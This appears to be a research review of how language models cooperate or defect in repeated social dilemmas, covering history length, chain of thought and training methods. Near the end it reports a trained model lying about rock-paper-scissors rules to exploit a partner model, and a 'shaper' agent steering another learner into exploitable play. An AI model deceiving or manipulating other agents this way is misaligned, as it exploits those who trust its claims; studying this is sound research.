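Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its play to the chance of the game ending, much as a selfish player who calculates correctly would. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99 per cent of the time when that chance was 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it was 25 per cent, and never when it was 75 per cent. A player who considered only the current round would have defected in all three tournaments.

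The mix of opponents also changed, because successful strategies multiplied from one phase of a tournament to the next. In the 75 per cent tournament, the only survivors were Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. The change in opponents explains little of Gemini's low cooperation, because matches in that tournament lasted 1.33 rounds on average. About three quarters of decisions were therefore opening moves, which a player makes before seeing any of the opponent's moves.

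GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more when the match was likely to end at once. In one explanation, it noted the 75 per cent chance of ending and cooperated anyway to build trust. It made only 194 decisions in that tournament before selection eliminated it, but the direction of the result is clear enough. Here the more cooperative model gave the future too much weight, though the same habit would have looked far-sighted in a game likely to last longer.

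The tournaments can't show whether reasoning caused the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers and GPT-4o-mini has no such mode, but the two models also come from different developers. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of the models are now old.

They also had two language models read a tenth of the players' explanations and mark any reference to how long the match might last. Where the two readers agreed, the results for Gemini were:

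| Chance of ending | Explanations that mention the horizon | Cooperation when mentioned | Cooperation when not mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64.6% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0% (two explanations) |

The share of the OpenAI models' explanations that mentioned the horizon fell from 58 to 43 to 30 per cent as the game got shorter, although the last figure comes from only ten explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros give overall rates of about 94 per cent for Gemini and 76 per cent for OpenAI. Combining their counts for the separate conditions gives only 70 and 58 per cent, so the overall rates are probably too high or use a different definition.

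The 25 per cent row is evidence against the idea that Gemini calculated correctly. A continuation probability of 0.75 is well above the threshold of 0.5, yet Gemini defected about twice as often when it mentioned the horizon than when it didn't. It therefore made the mistake of playing for the short term at this value in more than the single match against generous tit for tat. But the row combines Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 Flash, and either model may have mentioned the horizon more often after an opponent defected.

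Errors in the models' arithmetic give some further evidence that their reasoning affected their moves. In the coded sample from the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning the horizon. That time, it had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the right figure was 1.33. Four rounds would have been correct at a 25 per cent chance of ending, and cooperation would then have been reasonable. Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It described a 10 per cent chance of ending as high, decided to focus on the immediate payoff, and defected. Defection was still its best move, because its opponent played at random.

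### Do the models respond to the right things?

If a model solves the game in the prompt, its choices should change when the incentives change, and only then. Several results don't fit this pattern.

A selfish player in a single-round public goods game earns more by free-riding, whatever its starting points, so the textbook answer is never to contribute. Li and Shirado found that o1 contributed in 20 per cent of the main trials, and that in preliminary trials it cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. This suggests o1 wasn't simply applying the textbook answer.

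Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the public goods multiplier, which moves the threshold for sustaining cooperation:

| Multiplier | Continuation probability needed in a group of seven | o1-mini's mean contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.81 | 3.95 tokens |
| 1.6 | 0.56 | 5.39 tokens |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 1.43 tokens |

A far-sighted player should be most willing to contribute at 2.5, but o1-mini contributed least there. The figures for 1.2 and 2.5 come from one run each, so they may be partly noise.

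In games with more than two players, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated when it could see what each of the others had done, but behaved erratically when Yao and colleagues showed it only the total. The payoffs are the same in both versions, because a player's payoff depends on the others only through their total. The total hides who broke an agreement, but no player can punish one opponent separately in these games anyway.

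Reasoning models also sometimes cooperated because of bad arithmetic. In round 14, o1-preview argued that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise its own payoff whatever the others did. It had worked out only the case in which it was the sole member of its institution, where each token it contributes returns 1.6. With one other member, the return falls to 0.8 and contributing lowers its payoff.

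The free-riding by o1-mini is easier to defend. In round two, it wrote that the others were unlikely to contribute more without the threat of sanctions, so it would contribute nothing. It had considered how the others might respond and predicted that they would not. The other players were copies of o1-mini that often reasoned the same way, which helped make the prediction come true. Universal free-riding is an equilibrium of this game even when its end is unknown, so o1-mini's explanation is better evidence of pessimism about the other players than of a short planning horizon.

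### How to tell correct calculation from short-sightedness

Defection by itself settles nothing, because a short-sighted player and a far-sighted selfish one make the same move in many games. Their play differs only where future cooperation is possible and worth protecting:

| Game | Considers only the current round | Far-sighted and selfish | Cooperates by habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single round | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
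| Known last round, both certain of each other's rationality | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Known last round, opponent may reciprocate | Defects | Cooperates until near the end | Cooperates throughout |
| Continuation probability below the threshold | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Continuation probability well above the threshold, opponent reciprocates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

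A good test would therefore use continuation probabilities both above and below the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros did this, but Tewolde and colleagues did not. The prompt should also state the opponent's exact strategy, such as grim trigger. Otherwise, a far-sighted model that is pessimistic about its opponent would defect at every probability and look short-sighted.

Even then, a model might have learned a rule of thumb to defect in games that are likely to end soon. Changing the payoffs would expose this. With a continuation probability of 0.4 and the usual payoffs, defecting against grim trigger is worth about 5.7 points and cooperating 5. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4, the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Cooperating is then worth about 6.7 points and defecting still 5.7. A model that calculates should switch from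 defection to cooperation, although defecting still earns more in the current round and the game is no less likely to end.

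## Does reasoning over a long history weaken cooperation?

Models often cooperate less when they can see more of a game's history, and asking them to reason about it sometimes makes this worse. The main evidence comes from *The Memory Curse*, in which Jiayuan Liu and colleagues had seven open-weight models play games of up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. The content of the history mattered more than its length. Models kept cooperating after a long record of cooperation but stopped trying to repair the relationship after a long record of defection. Removing the chain of thought prevented some of the collapses in cooperation, but hardly any in the study's two reasoning models.

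### Up to 80 rounds of visible history

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Two are reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The other five are Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B. The prompt asked every model to reason in up to 500 words before choosing. Two or three copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma or the trust game. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds they showed the copies, from 0 to 80, and ran each setting three times. The history listed moves and payoffs but not the models' earlier reasoning.

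The prompt included a 99 per cent chance of another round, a warning that the other player might react to the model's move, and long-run payoff as the goal. It contained more guidance than the reminder about the total score that helped Qwen3-8B. A continuation probability of 0.99 is also far above the threshold for cooperation in all four games.

With so many rounds to come, players lose a lot by giving up on cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 200 points for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection and one cooperates once, losing 100 points. If the other responds and both cooperate from then on, the first player gains an extra 100 points in each of the 99 further rounds expected, or 9,900 in total. One attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 100/9,900, or about 1 per cent.

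The table shows how often the models cooperated in six of the 18 combinations:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
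| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Cooperation was unsurprisingly low with no visible history, because players who can't see the past can't reward or punish each other. It rose sharply when two rounds were visible. In 15 of the 18 combinations, cooperation was at least 21 percentage points lower with 80 visible rounds than with two. In the other three, which all involve Mistral-7B, it was between 3 and 12 points lower.

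Some of these collapses are milder than they look. In the traveller's dilemma, only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder still earned 3.97 points per round on average, because the lower of the two claims was nearly always 4. A complete collapse would have reduced its average to 2.

The averages also give a lot of weight to late rounds. The games seem to have run for all 500 rounds, although with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, fewer than one in 100 would last that long. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B earned an average of 114 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The average rises to 134 when each round is weighted by the chance of reaching it.

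### Ten combinations that stayed cooperative

In the other ten combinations of model and game, cooperation was above 97 per cent with 80 visible rounds. Five were in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder were each stable in three games, Llama-4-Scout in two, and Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B in one each. Liu and colleagues say that cooperation in these combinations never fell below 95 per cent. This holds only from two visible rounds upwards, and even then with one exception: Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation in the trust game was 90.2 per cent with ten visible rounds.

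Liu and colleagues suggest that these models notice evidence of defection and override it by thinking about the future. However, eight of the ten cooperated 100.0 per cent of the time with 80 visible rounds, so there were hardly any defections to override. These eight results don't show whether a model would keep cooperating after others defect. Qwen2.5-Coder provides better evidence in the public goods and trust games, where it cooperated about 98 per cent of the time despite occasional defections. In one explanation, it noted that one or two players had sometimes deviated, then contributed anyway because most had cooperated.

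A longer history can also make people either more or less cooperative. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with changing, anonymous partners. Each student saw between zero and four of the previous rounds with the current partner. Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, when students saw two rounds. Students who saw a longer record of unbroken cooperation were less likely to defect. But after unbroken mutual defection, those who saw two to four rounds were less likely to try cooperating again than those who saw only one. No student saw more than four rounds, so we can't infer from this experiment how people would respond to 80.

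### Replacing defections with invented cooperation

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round history in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Only the most recent rounds were real. The table compares the results with those from the main experiment:

| Model | 80 real rounds | Only 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
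| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

All five models cooperated more when given the invented history than when given the real one, although both covered 80 rounds, so prompt length alone can't explain the collapse. Hiding old defections accounts for only part of the recovery. For Gemma, it raised cooperation by about 42 points, and the invented rounds added another 33. Any sensible player would trust a partner more after 78 rounds of apparent cooperation, so the extra 33 points don't show that a bias has gone away.

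A model that considered only the current round would defect however good its partner's record was. These models responded to the record, so the result is hard to explain as one-round calculation. They were reacting to past defections rather than considering what cooperation could still earn.

Gemma's explanations in the trust game illustrate the difference. With no history, it compared the 20 points it might get by defecting with the alternatives, considering only the current round, and defected. With two visible rounds, it cooperated to break a run of defections. In round 256 of a game with 80 visible rounds, it wrote that the other player "continues to consistently choose A1" (defection) and that there was no reason to change. But the other player was a copy of Gemma that could see the same history. Gemma treated its partner's defections as fixed, although they may have been a response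 to its own.

GPT-OSS-20B made recovery even less likely in the public goods game. With 20 visible rounds, it decided to contribute only after a round in which both other players had contributed. If all three copies follow this rule, none of them will ever contribute again.

A model can get stuck on an old defection even when the history is much shorter. In one game against tit for tat, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that their DeepSeek model correctly identified its opponent in round ten, then reread one of its own defections from round three and abandoned the correct answer within about eight sentences. When the opponent was hard to identify, the model spent up to half of its reasoning rereading the history and revising earlier conclusions.

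Another possible explanation is copying. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier research that found a "frequency bias" in language models, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt. In the trust game, the 78 invented rounds repeated the label A0 for both players, which would make a model with this bias more likely to cooperate. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did little more than copy. In the last round of one public goods game, its reasoning consisted only of the previous round's result, and it then repeated its previous move.

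In the traveller's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also mixed mutual defection into the invented rounds. This cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8 to 3.1 per cent, but a model that copies and a model that distrusts its partner would both respond this way. Swapping the labels at random between rounds would help distinguish the two, because the history could then show steady cooperation without making either label more common.

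### When a longer history doesn't cause distrust

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that an older model, Llama 2, cooperated more when it saw a longer history, even though cooperating was a mistake. Over 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when it saw the last ten rounds but returned to cooperation when it saw the whole history. The amount of history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. Long histories may therefore sometimes be harder for a model to use, whether the errors make it cooperate too much or too little.

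In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues also found that erasing defections did not restore cooperation. They tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and removed the opponent's defections from the record late in a 20-round game. Cooperation then fell by 5.1 points, compared with 5.4 points in games where they removed nothing. This is weak evidence against *The Memory Curse*, because the opponent defected in every round and the models had no good reason to start cooperating again.

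Players may be able to return to cooperation without forgetting any of their history if they can communicate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one type of agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without communication and 22 per cent of the time when players could exchange messages. A player can use messages to tell its partner what it intends to do next, which a record of past moves doesn't show.

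### Less talk of cooperation, but no more talk of danger

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the reasoning of five models. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, the frequency of defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" changed by at most 11 per cent, while cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer in all five models. The drop ranged from 7 per cent for Llama-4-Scout to 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

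A second count compared forward-looking words, such as "future" and "long-term", with words about risk and past patterns. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking words made up 50 per cent of the total in the stable combinations and 34 per cent in the others. In the others, the models' reasoning seems to have focused less on the gains from cooperating, without expressing noticeably more fear.

These counts can't show whether the reasoning or the defection came first. After 200 rounds of mutual defection, a model has little cooperation to write about. The word lists are also crude. They count "mutual" as cooperative even in "mutual defection", and "consistently" as backward-looking even in a sentence about consistent cooperation.

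Better evidence comes from public goods games in which one player saw two past rounds and the other two saw 80. GPT-OSS-20B contributed 37.7 per cent of the time with the short history and 5.0 per cent with the long one. Mistral-7B contributed 70.6 per cent of the time with the short history and 48.8 per cent with the long one. Players with short and long histories were in the same games, so the difference can't come from some groups starting worse than others. For Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, the two rates were almost equal.

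### Removing the chain of thought

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with an instruction to output only the chosen action. The table shows cooperation with two visible rounds and then with 80:

| Model and game | With a chain of thought | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8% → 6.9% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 88.9% → 8.0% | 96.8% → 85.2% |
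| Gemma-3-12B, traveller's dilemma | 70.3% → 35.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 74.0% → 53.0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% → 20.6% | 96.8% → 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% → 7.3% | 90.6% → 1.6% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, raised it in four and made no difference in seven. The average reduction was about 10 points. Liu and colleagues singled out the trust game because the effect on Llama-3.3-70B was largest there. The model cooperated 100 per cent of the time without a chain of thought and 6.9 per cent with one. In the other three games, with the same 80 visible rounds, it cooperated 100 per cent of the time either way.

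GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 points both with and without a chain of thought, but it fell sooner with one. With five rounds of history visible, the model cooperated 36.2 per cent of the time with a chain of thought and 85.4 per cent without.

With a chain of thought, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in 15 combinations when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. Without one, it fell that much in eight combinations, six of which involved the two GPT-OSS models. These are the only reasoning models tested, so there is little sign that reasoning causes the collapse in such models. However, both were trained to reason before they answer, and they may have done so even when told to output only the action.

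Without a chain of thought, some models repeated the same action whatever had happened, so they could not retaliate for past defections or reciprocate cooperation. Gemma, for example, always cooperated in the traveller's dilemma and never did in the public goods game, whether two or 80 rounds were visible.

These data may also contain a mistake, possibly because some runs used the wrong prompt. Without a chain of thought, Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game was zero at every history length except three rounds, where it was 79.2 per cent, close to the 71.0 per cent it reached with reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game was 100 per cent at every history length from one round upwards except three rounds, where it fell to 60.9 per cent.

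Nobody has run a comparable test on newer models. Tewolde and colleagues found almost no difference between Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, but in their main games the model could see only three past rounds.

### Training Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning

To test whether thinking about the future prevents the collapse, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game. The examples came from six models. Another language model scored them for how far they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how closely they referred to the history, and the researchers kept only those with high scores. They then tested the trained model on all four games, three of which it had not seen in training. With 80 visible rounds, the results were:

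| Game | Cooperation before training | Cooperation after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The effect is large, but the model could have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. Liu and colleagues didn't select the forward-looking examples by their final move, but 98 per cent of those examples still ended in cooperation, so the model was trained almost entirely on arguments for cooperating followed by cooperation.

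A match against an opponent that always defects would help show whether the model had learned to look ahead or only to cooperate. A model that looks ahead should soon start defecting, because cooperation would bring no future benefit, while one that had only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating. It would also help to train another copy on cooperative examples that don't mention the future.

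The transfer to other games is weaker evidence than it seems. The game descriptions label the cooperative move A0 in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, so a model that chose A0 out of habit would cooperate almost perfectly in all three. That habit can't explain cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim and the cooperative move is A3. The trained model did learn something more general there, but it cooperated less reliably. With 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, 12 to 25 per cent of runs still ended with the players undercutting each other.

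## Does training reward greedy play?

Some kinds of training reward greedy play, but there is only weak evidence that the training of reasoning models does. When researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models on repeated dilemmas, the models became greedy even though the reward covered all ten rounds. But reasoning models learn mainly from mathematics and code, where there is no other player. Researchers measured cooperation in two small models before and after mathematical training, and found that it collapsed in one and hardly changed in the other.

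### How reasoning models learn

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group. GRPO makes every step of an answer, including its chain of thought, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

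In mathematics training, nobody reacts to the model's answer, and no later round follows. According to the training-objective hypothesis, models then approach social dilemmas like exam questions, looking for the option with the best payoff and treating the other player's behaviour as fixed. Non-reasoning chat models learn more from human preferences, through training that favours the kinds of answers people choose when comparing them. If people tend to prefer considerate answers, this training could make a model cooperative by default, and training on mathematics might then weaken that default.

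The lack of a later round can't be the whole explanation, though. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that preference training also usually treats each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. If that alone made models greedy, chat models would be greedy too. The difference would have to come from what earns the reward, which is a correct answer for reasoning models and a person's approval for chat models.

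Mathematical training could also lower cooperation without making models greedy, by making them better at working out games. These models would defect more in single-round games but cooperate more in long games with partners who reciprocate. Models that had learned to be greedy would cooperate less in both.

The studies that suggest training causes greedy play did not test this. Jung and colleagues present their results as a contrast between training objectives, but their models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Li and Shirado also compared finished models. Tewolde and colleagues blame "the current training paradigm towards reasoning models", but they cite the 2025 studies for this and add no evidence about training.

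### Training on repeated dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on social dilemmas. Two copies of a model played ten rounds against each other, and GRPO then updated the model to raise each player's own total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less.

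One of the three games was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt used the labels A and B for the moves and didn't include the game's name. All the models' averages started above 1 point per round and gradually fell to 1, the payoff for mutual defection, although mutual cooperation would have earned 3.

In another game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player. If their claims exceed the supply, they get shares in proportion to what they claimed. The pair earns most when each kind of item goes to the player who values it more. After training, the models claimed as much as they could of everything.

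The last game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players exchange messages and then claim shares of a set of coins. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins at 10 points and who at 1. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

The fixed length of the training games probably didn't cause the greedy play. Every game lasted ten rounds, so the models might have learned that nothing follows round ten and so, by backward induction, played greedily from the start. But Piche and colleagues report that games of random length made no difference.

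### Why the longer horizon didn't help

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for retaliation within a game. If the model's partner punishes defection, defecting brings a lower total reward, and training makes it less likely. But each update improves the model's play against the partner's current behaviour, without accounting for the partner's own learning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliation has to be severe to outweigh the gain from defecting. Suppose that the other player is about to cooperate and reacts only to the model's last move. Defecting gains the model 2 points now. If it lowers the other player's chance of cooperating next round by d, and the model then returns to cooperating, the model loses an expected 3d points in that round. Piche and colleagues weighted each round at 0.9 times the one before, which reduces the loss to 2.7d. Defecting therefore scores higher unless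 d is at least 0.74.

A model that cooperates mostly by default won't retaliate strongly when its partner defects. In Jung and colleagues' games, Llama-3.1-8B even cooperated more after being exploited. Training two copies of such a model together teaches both to defect. Once both always defect, a copy that cooperates loses a point without changing the other's behaviour. However, Qwen3-8B retaliated almost every time in the same study, so weak retaliation may not explain the result for every model that Piche and colleagues used.

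Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a new model by ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen partner that reliably reciprocated, and the new model learned to cooperate. It still maximised only its own reward, so selfish training over several rounds can produce cooperation if the partner already makes cooperation worthwhile.

Piche and colleagues also tried rewarding each player for the pair's combined score. Models trained this way cooperated almost perfectly in Trust-and-Split, earning 49.9 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for the greedy models. But they cooperated unconditionally. Against a greedy model, a cooperator earned 17.5 points and the greedy model earned 50.6.

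### Advantage Alignment

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method some of them had helped develop for small neural networks. The method assumes the other player is more likely to choose moves that bring it a higher return. A model can therefore encourage good treatment by making sure it brings the other player a higher return.

The method changes how much credit a move receives during training. Let A₁(t) be the model's own advantage in round t, meaning how much better its total from that round onwards was than in comparable games. Let A₂(t) be the other player's advantage in the same round. The credit for the model's move is

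A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

Here γ is the weight that makes distant rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the added term. With β at 0, only A₁(t) remains, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The sum in square brackets records how well earlier rounds went for the model. Multiplying it by A₂(t) has the following effect:

| Earlier rounds went | A move that helps the other player becomes | A move that hurts the other player becomes |
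| --- | --- | --- |
| Well for the model | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly for the model | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the model and +3 for the other player. Ordinary training would discourage it. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With these values and one earlier round in which the model's advantage was +1, the credit is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 0.9, or about +0.2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is about −2.2, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

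The calculation needs the other player's rewards only during training. Afterwards, the model plays from an ordinary prompt. Piche and colleagues also had the model play half its training games against older versions of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt only to its own latest habits.

The table shows points per round for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over eight training runs. The greedy players in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split learned to play through ordinary reinforcement learning. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the player named first.

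| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator, cooperator | About 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

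Against a greedy player, the Advantage Alignment model earned almost as much as it would have by playing greedily itself. It also exploited unconditional cooperators, so it had learned reciprocity more than kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with itself and lost to a constant defector only in the first round. When Piche and colleagues set β to 0 and kept everything else the same, every run produced a greedy model again.

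The method isn't reliable yet. About two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo-3-7B in Trust-and-Split without retuning the settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. If β is too high, training can reward a model for doing badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Training for reasoning evidently did not make GPT-OSS-120B greedy in every setting, since it was too trusting in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues froze the model at low reasoning effort and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one printed example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner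 was lying.

### Steering what another model learns

Advantage Alignment belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour changes what others learn. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested another such method on Gemma-2-2B, a small non-reasoning model. It answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it had no chain of thought. When two copies learned independently in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, both ended up always defecting. Training can therefore produce greedy play even in models that write no reasoning.

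Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one copy with a "shaper". The ordinary learner updated after every game, but the shaper updated only after a series of five, using its total reward from the series. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn which moves influenced its partner's later behaviour.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered its partner into play that it could exploit. In a stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, it led both players to higher payoffs. An agent that looks far enough ahead to influence another learner can therefore use that influence to exploit the learner or to benefit them both.

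### Cooperation before and after mathematical training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of the hypothesis. Its team overlaps with that of *The Memory Curse*. The team compared three versions of open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, from seven families: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that developers had then trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played 200-round games and saw either the previous two rounds or the previous 40. The researchers told the models in the prompt that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run payoff.

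In one family, DeepSeekMath-7B, the last stage was GRPO for mathematics. With 40 visible rounds, average cooperation changed as follows:

| Game | Base model | After example answers | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 97% | 41% | 14% |
| Assurance game | 99% | 82% | 75% |

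This is the best evidence that mathematical training reduces cooperation. Cooperation fell slightly after GRPO in the assurance game, where players join a project that pays off only if enough others join. In that game, cooperating is the best response when others cooperate, even in a single round, so a greedy model would have less reason to stop cooperating.

The volunteer's dilemma doesn't fit as well, because GRPO made the model less cooperative without making it better at maximising its payoff. In this game, all three players receive a benefit if at least one volunteers, but each volunteer pays a cost. When the cost was an eighth of the benefit, the model volunteered 16.5 per cent of the time after GRPO. On average, a player could then expect at least one of the other two to volunteer at most 33 per cent of the time. Refusing was worth at most 0.33 of the benefit, while volunteering was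 worth 0.875, so even a player who cared only about the current round should have volunteered far more often.

The example answers had already lowered cooperation by more than GRPO did in four of the five games. Part of that earlier fall may be an artefact, because some base models hardly responded to the game. The base version of SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, may have just picked the first option. It cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time in all five games, but almost always made the lowest claim in the traveller's dilemma, where the highest claim is the cooperative choice.

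The other family with mathematical training, Nemotron-Cascade-8B, gives a cleaner comparison because its developer released a version after each of several stages. The table shows average cooperation across six games:

| Latest training stage | Single decision | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| Example answers | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
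| Human preferences | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered cooperation slightly in single decisions and raised it slightly in repeated games. Training on code lowered cooperation by 2 to 6 points. Over the last three stages, cooperation fell by 5.7 points in single decisions and by less than 3 points in repeated games. These changes are much smaller than the drop in DeepSeekMath and most of the gaps that Li and Shirado found in 2025.

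The two families differ in too many ways to say why. Nemotron had already gone through preference and instruction training, which may have protected it. It had also been fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, so any harm from learning to reason could have occurred before the mathematics stage.

Preference training didn't reliably make models cooperative by default either. Six of the seven families went through some form of it. With 40 visible rounds in the public goods game, contributions rose in three of them, most in Zephyr-7B (from 54 to 89 per cent), and fell in the other three, most in Nemotron (from 53 to 41 per cent). In single decisions, however, preference training raised Nemotron's cooperation.

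### Rewarding a whole team

Some developers now train models on long tasks that involve other agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies. The copies divided up tasks, exchanged messages and reviewed one another's work, and all received credit for the team's result. If greedy play came only from training models individually, this approach should have substantially reduced it.

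As training went on, the agents offered one another more help, but they did not become steadily more cooperative in social dilemmas. Their cooperation varied with incentives and enforcement. One possible reason is that teammates who share a reward never have to choose between their own payoff and the group's, so they can learn to coordinate without learning how to deal with someone whose interests differ.

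### Learning greed from reasoning traces

A model might also learn greedy play by imitation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers train even non-reasoning models on reasoning traces (chains of thought from earlier models). If so, a non-reasoning model could repeat the conclusion that defecting always gives a higher payoff without going through the same reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, since fine-tuning on example answers lowered cooperation in many of their comparisons. But the seven families learned from different examples, and the study doesn't separate those with long reasoning from the rest. *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise one's own points may also be enough to explain the defection there.

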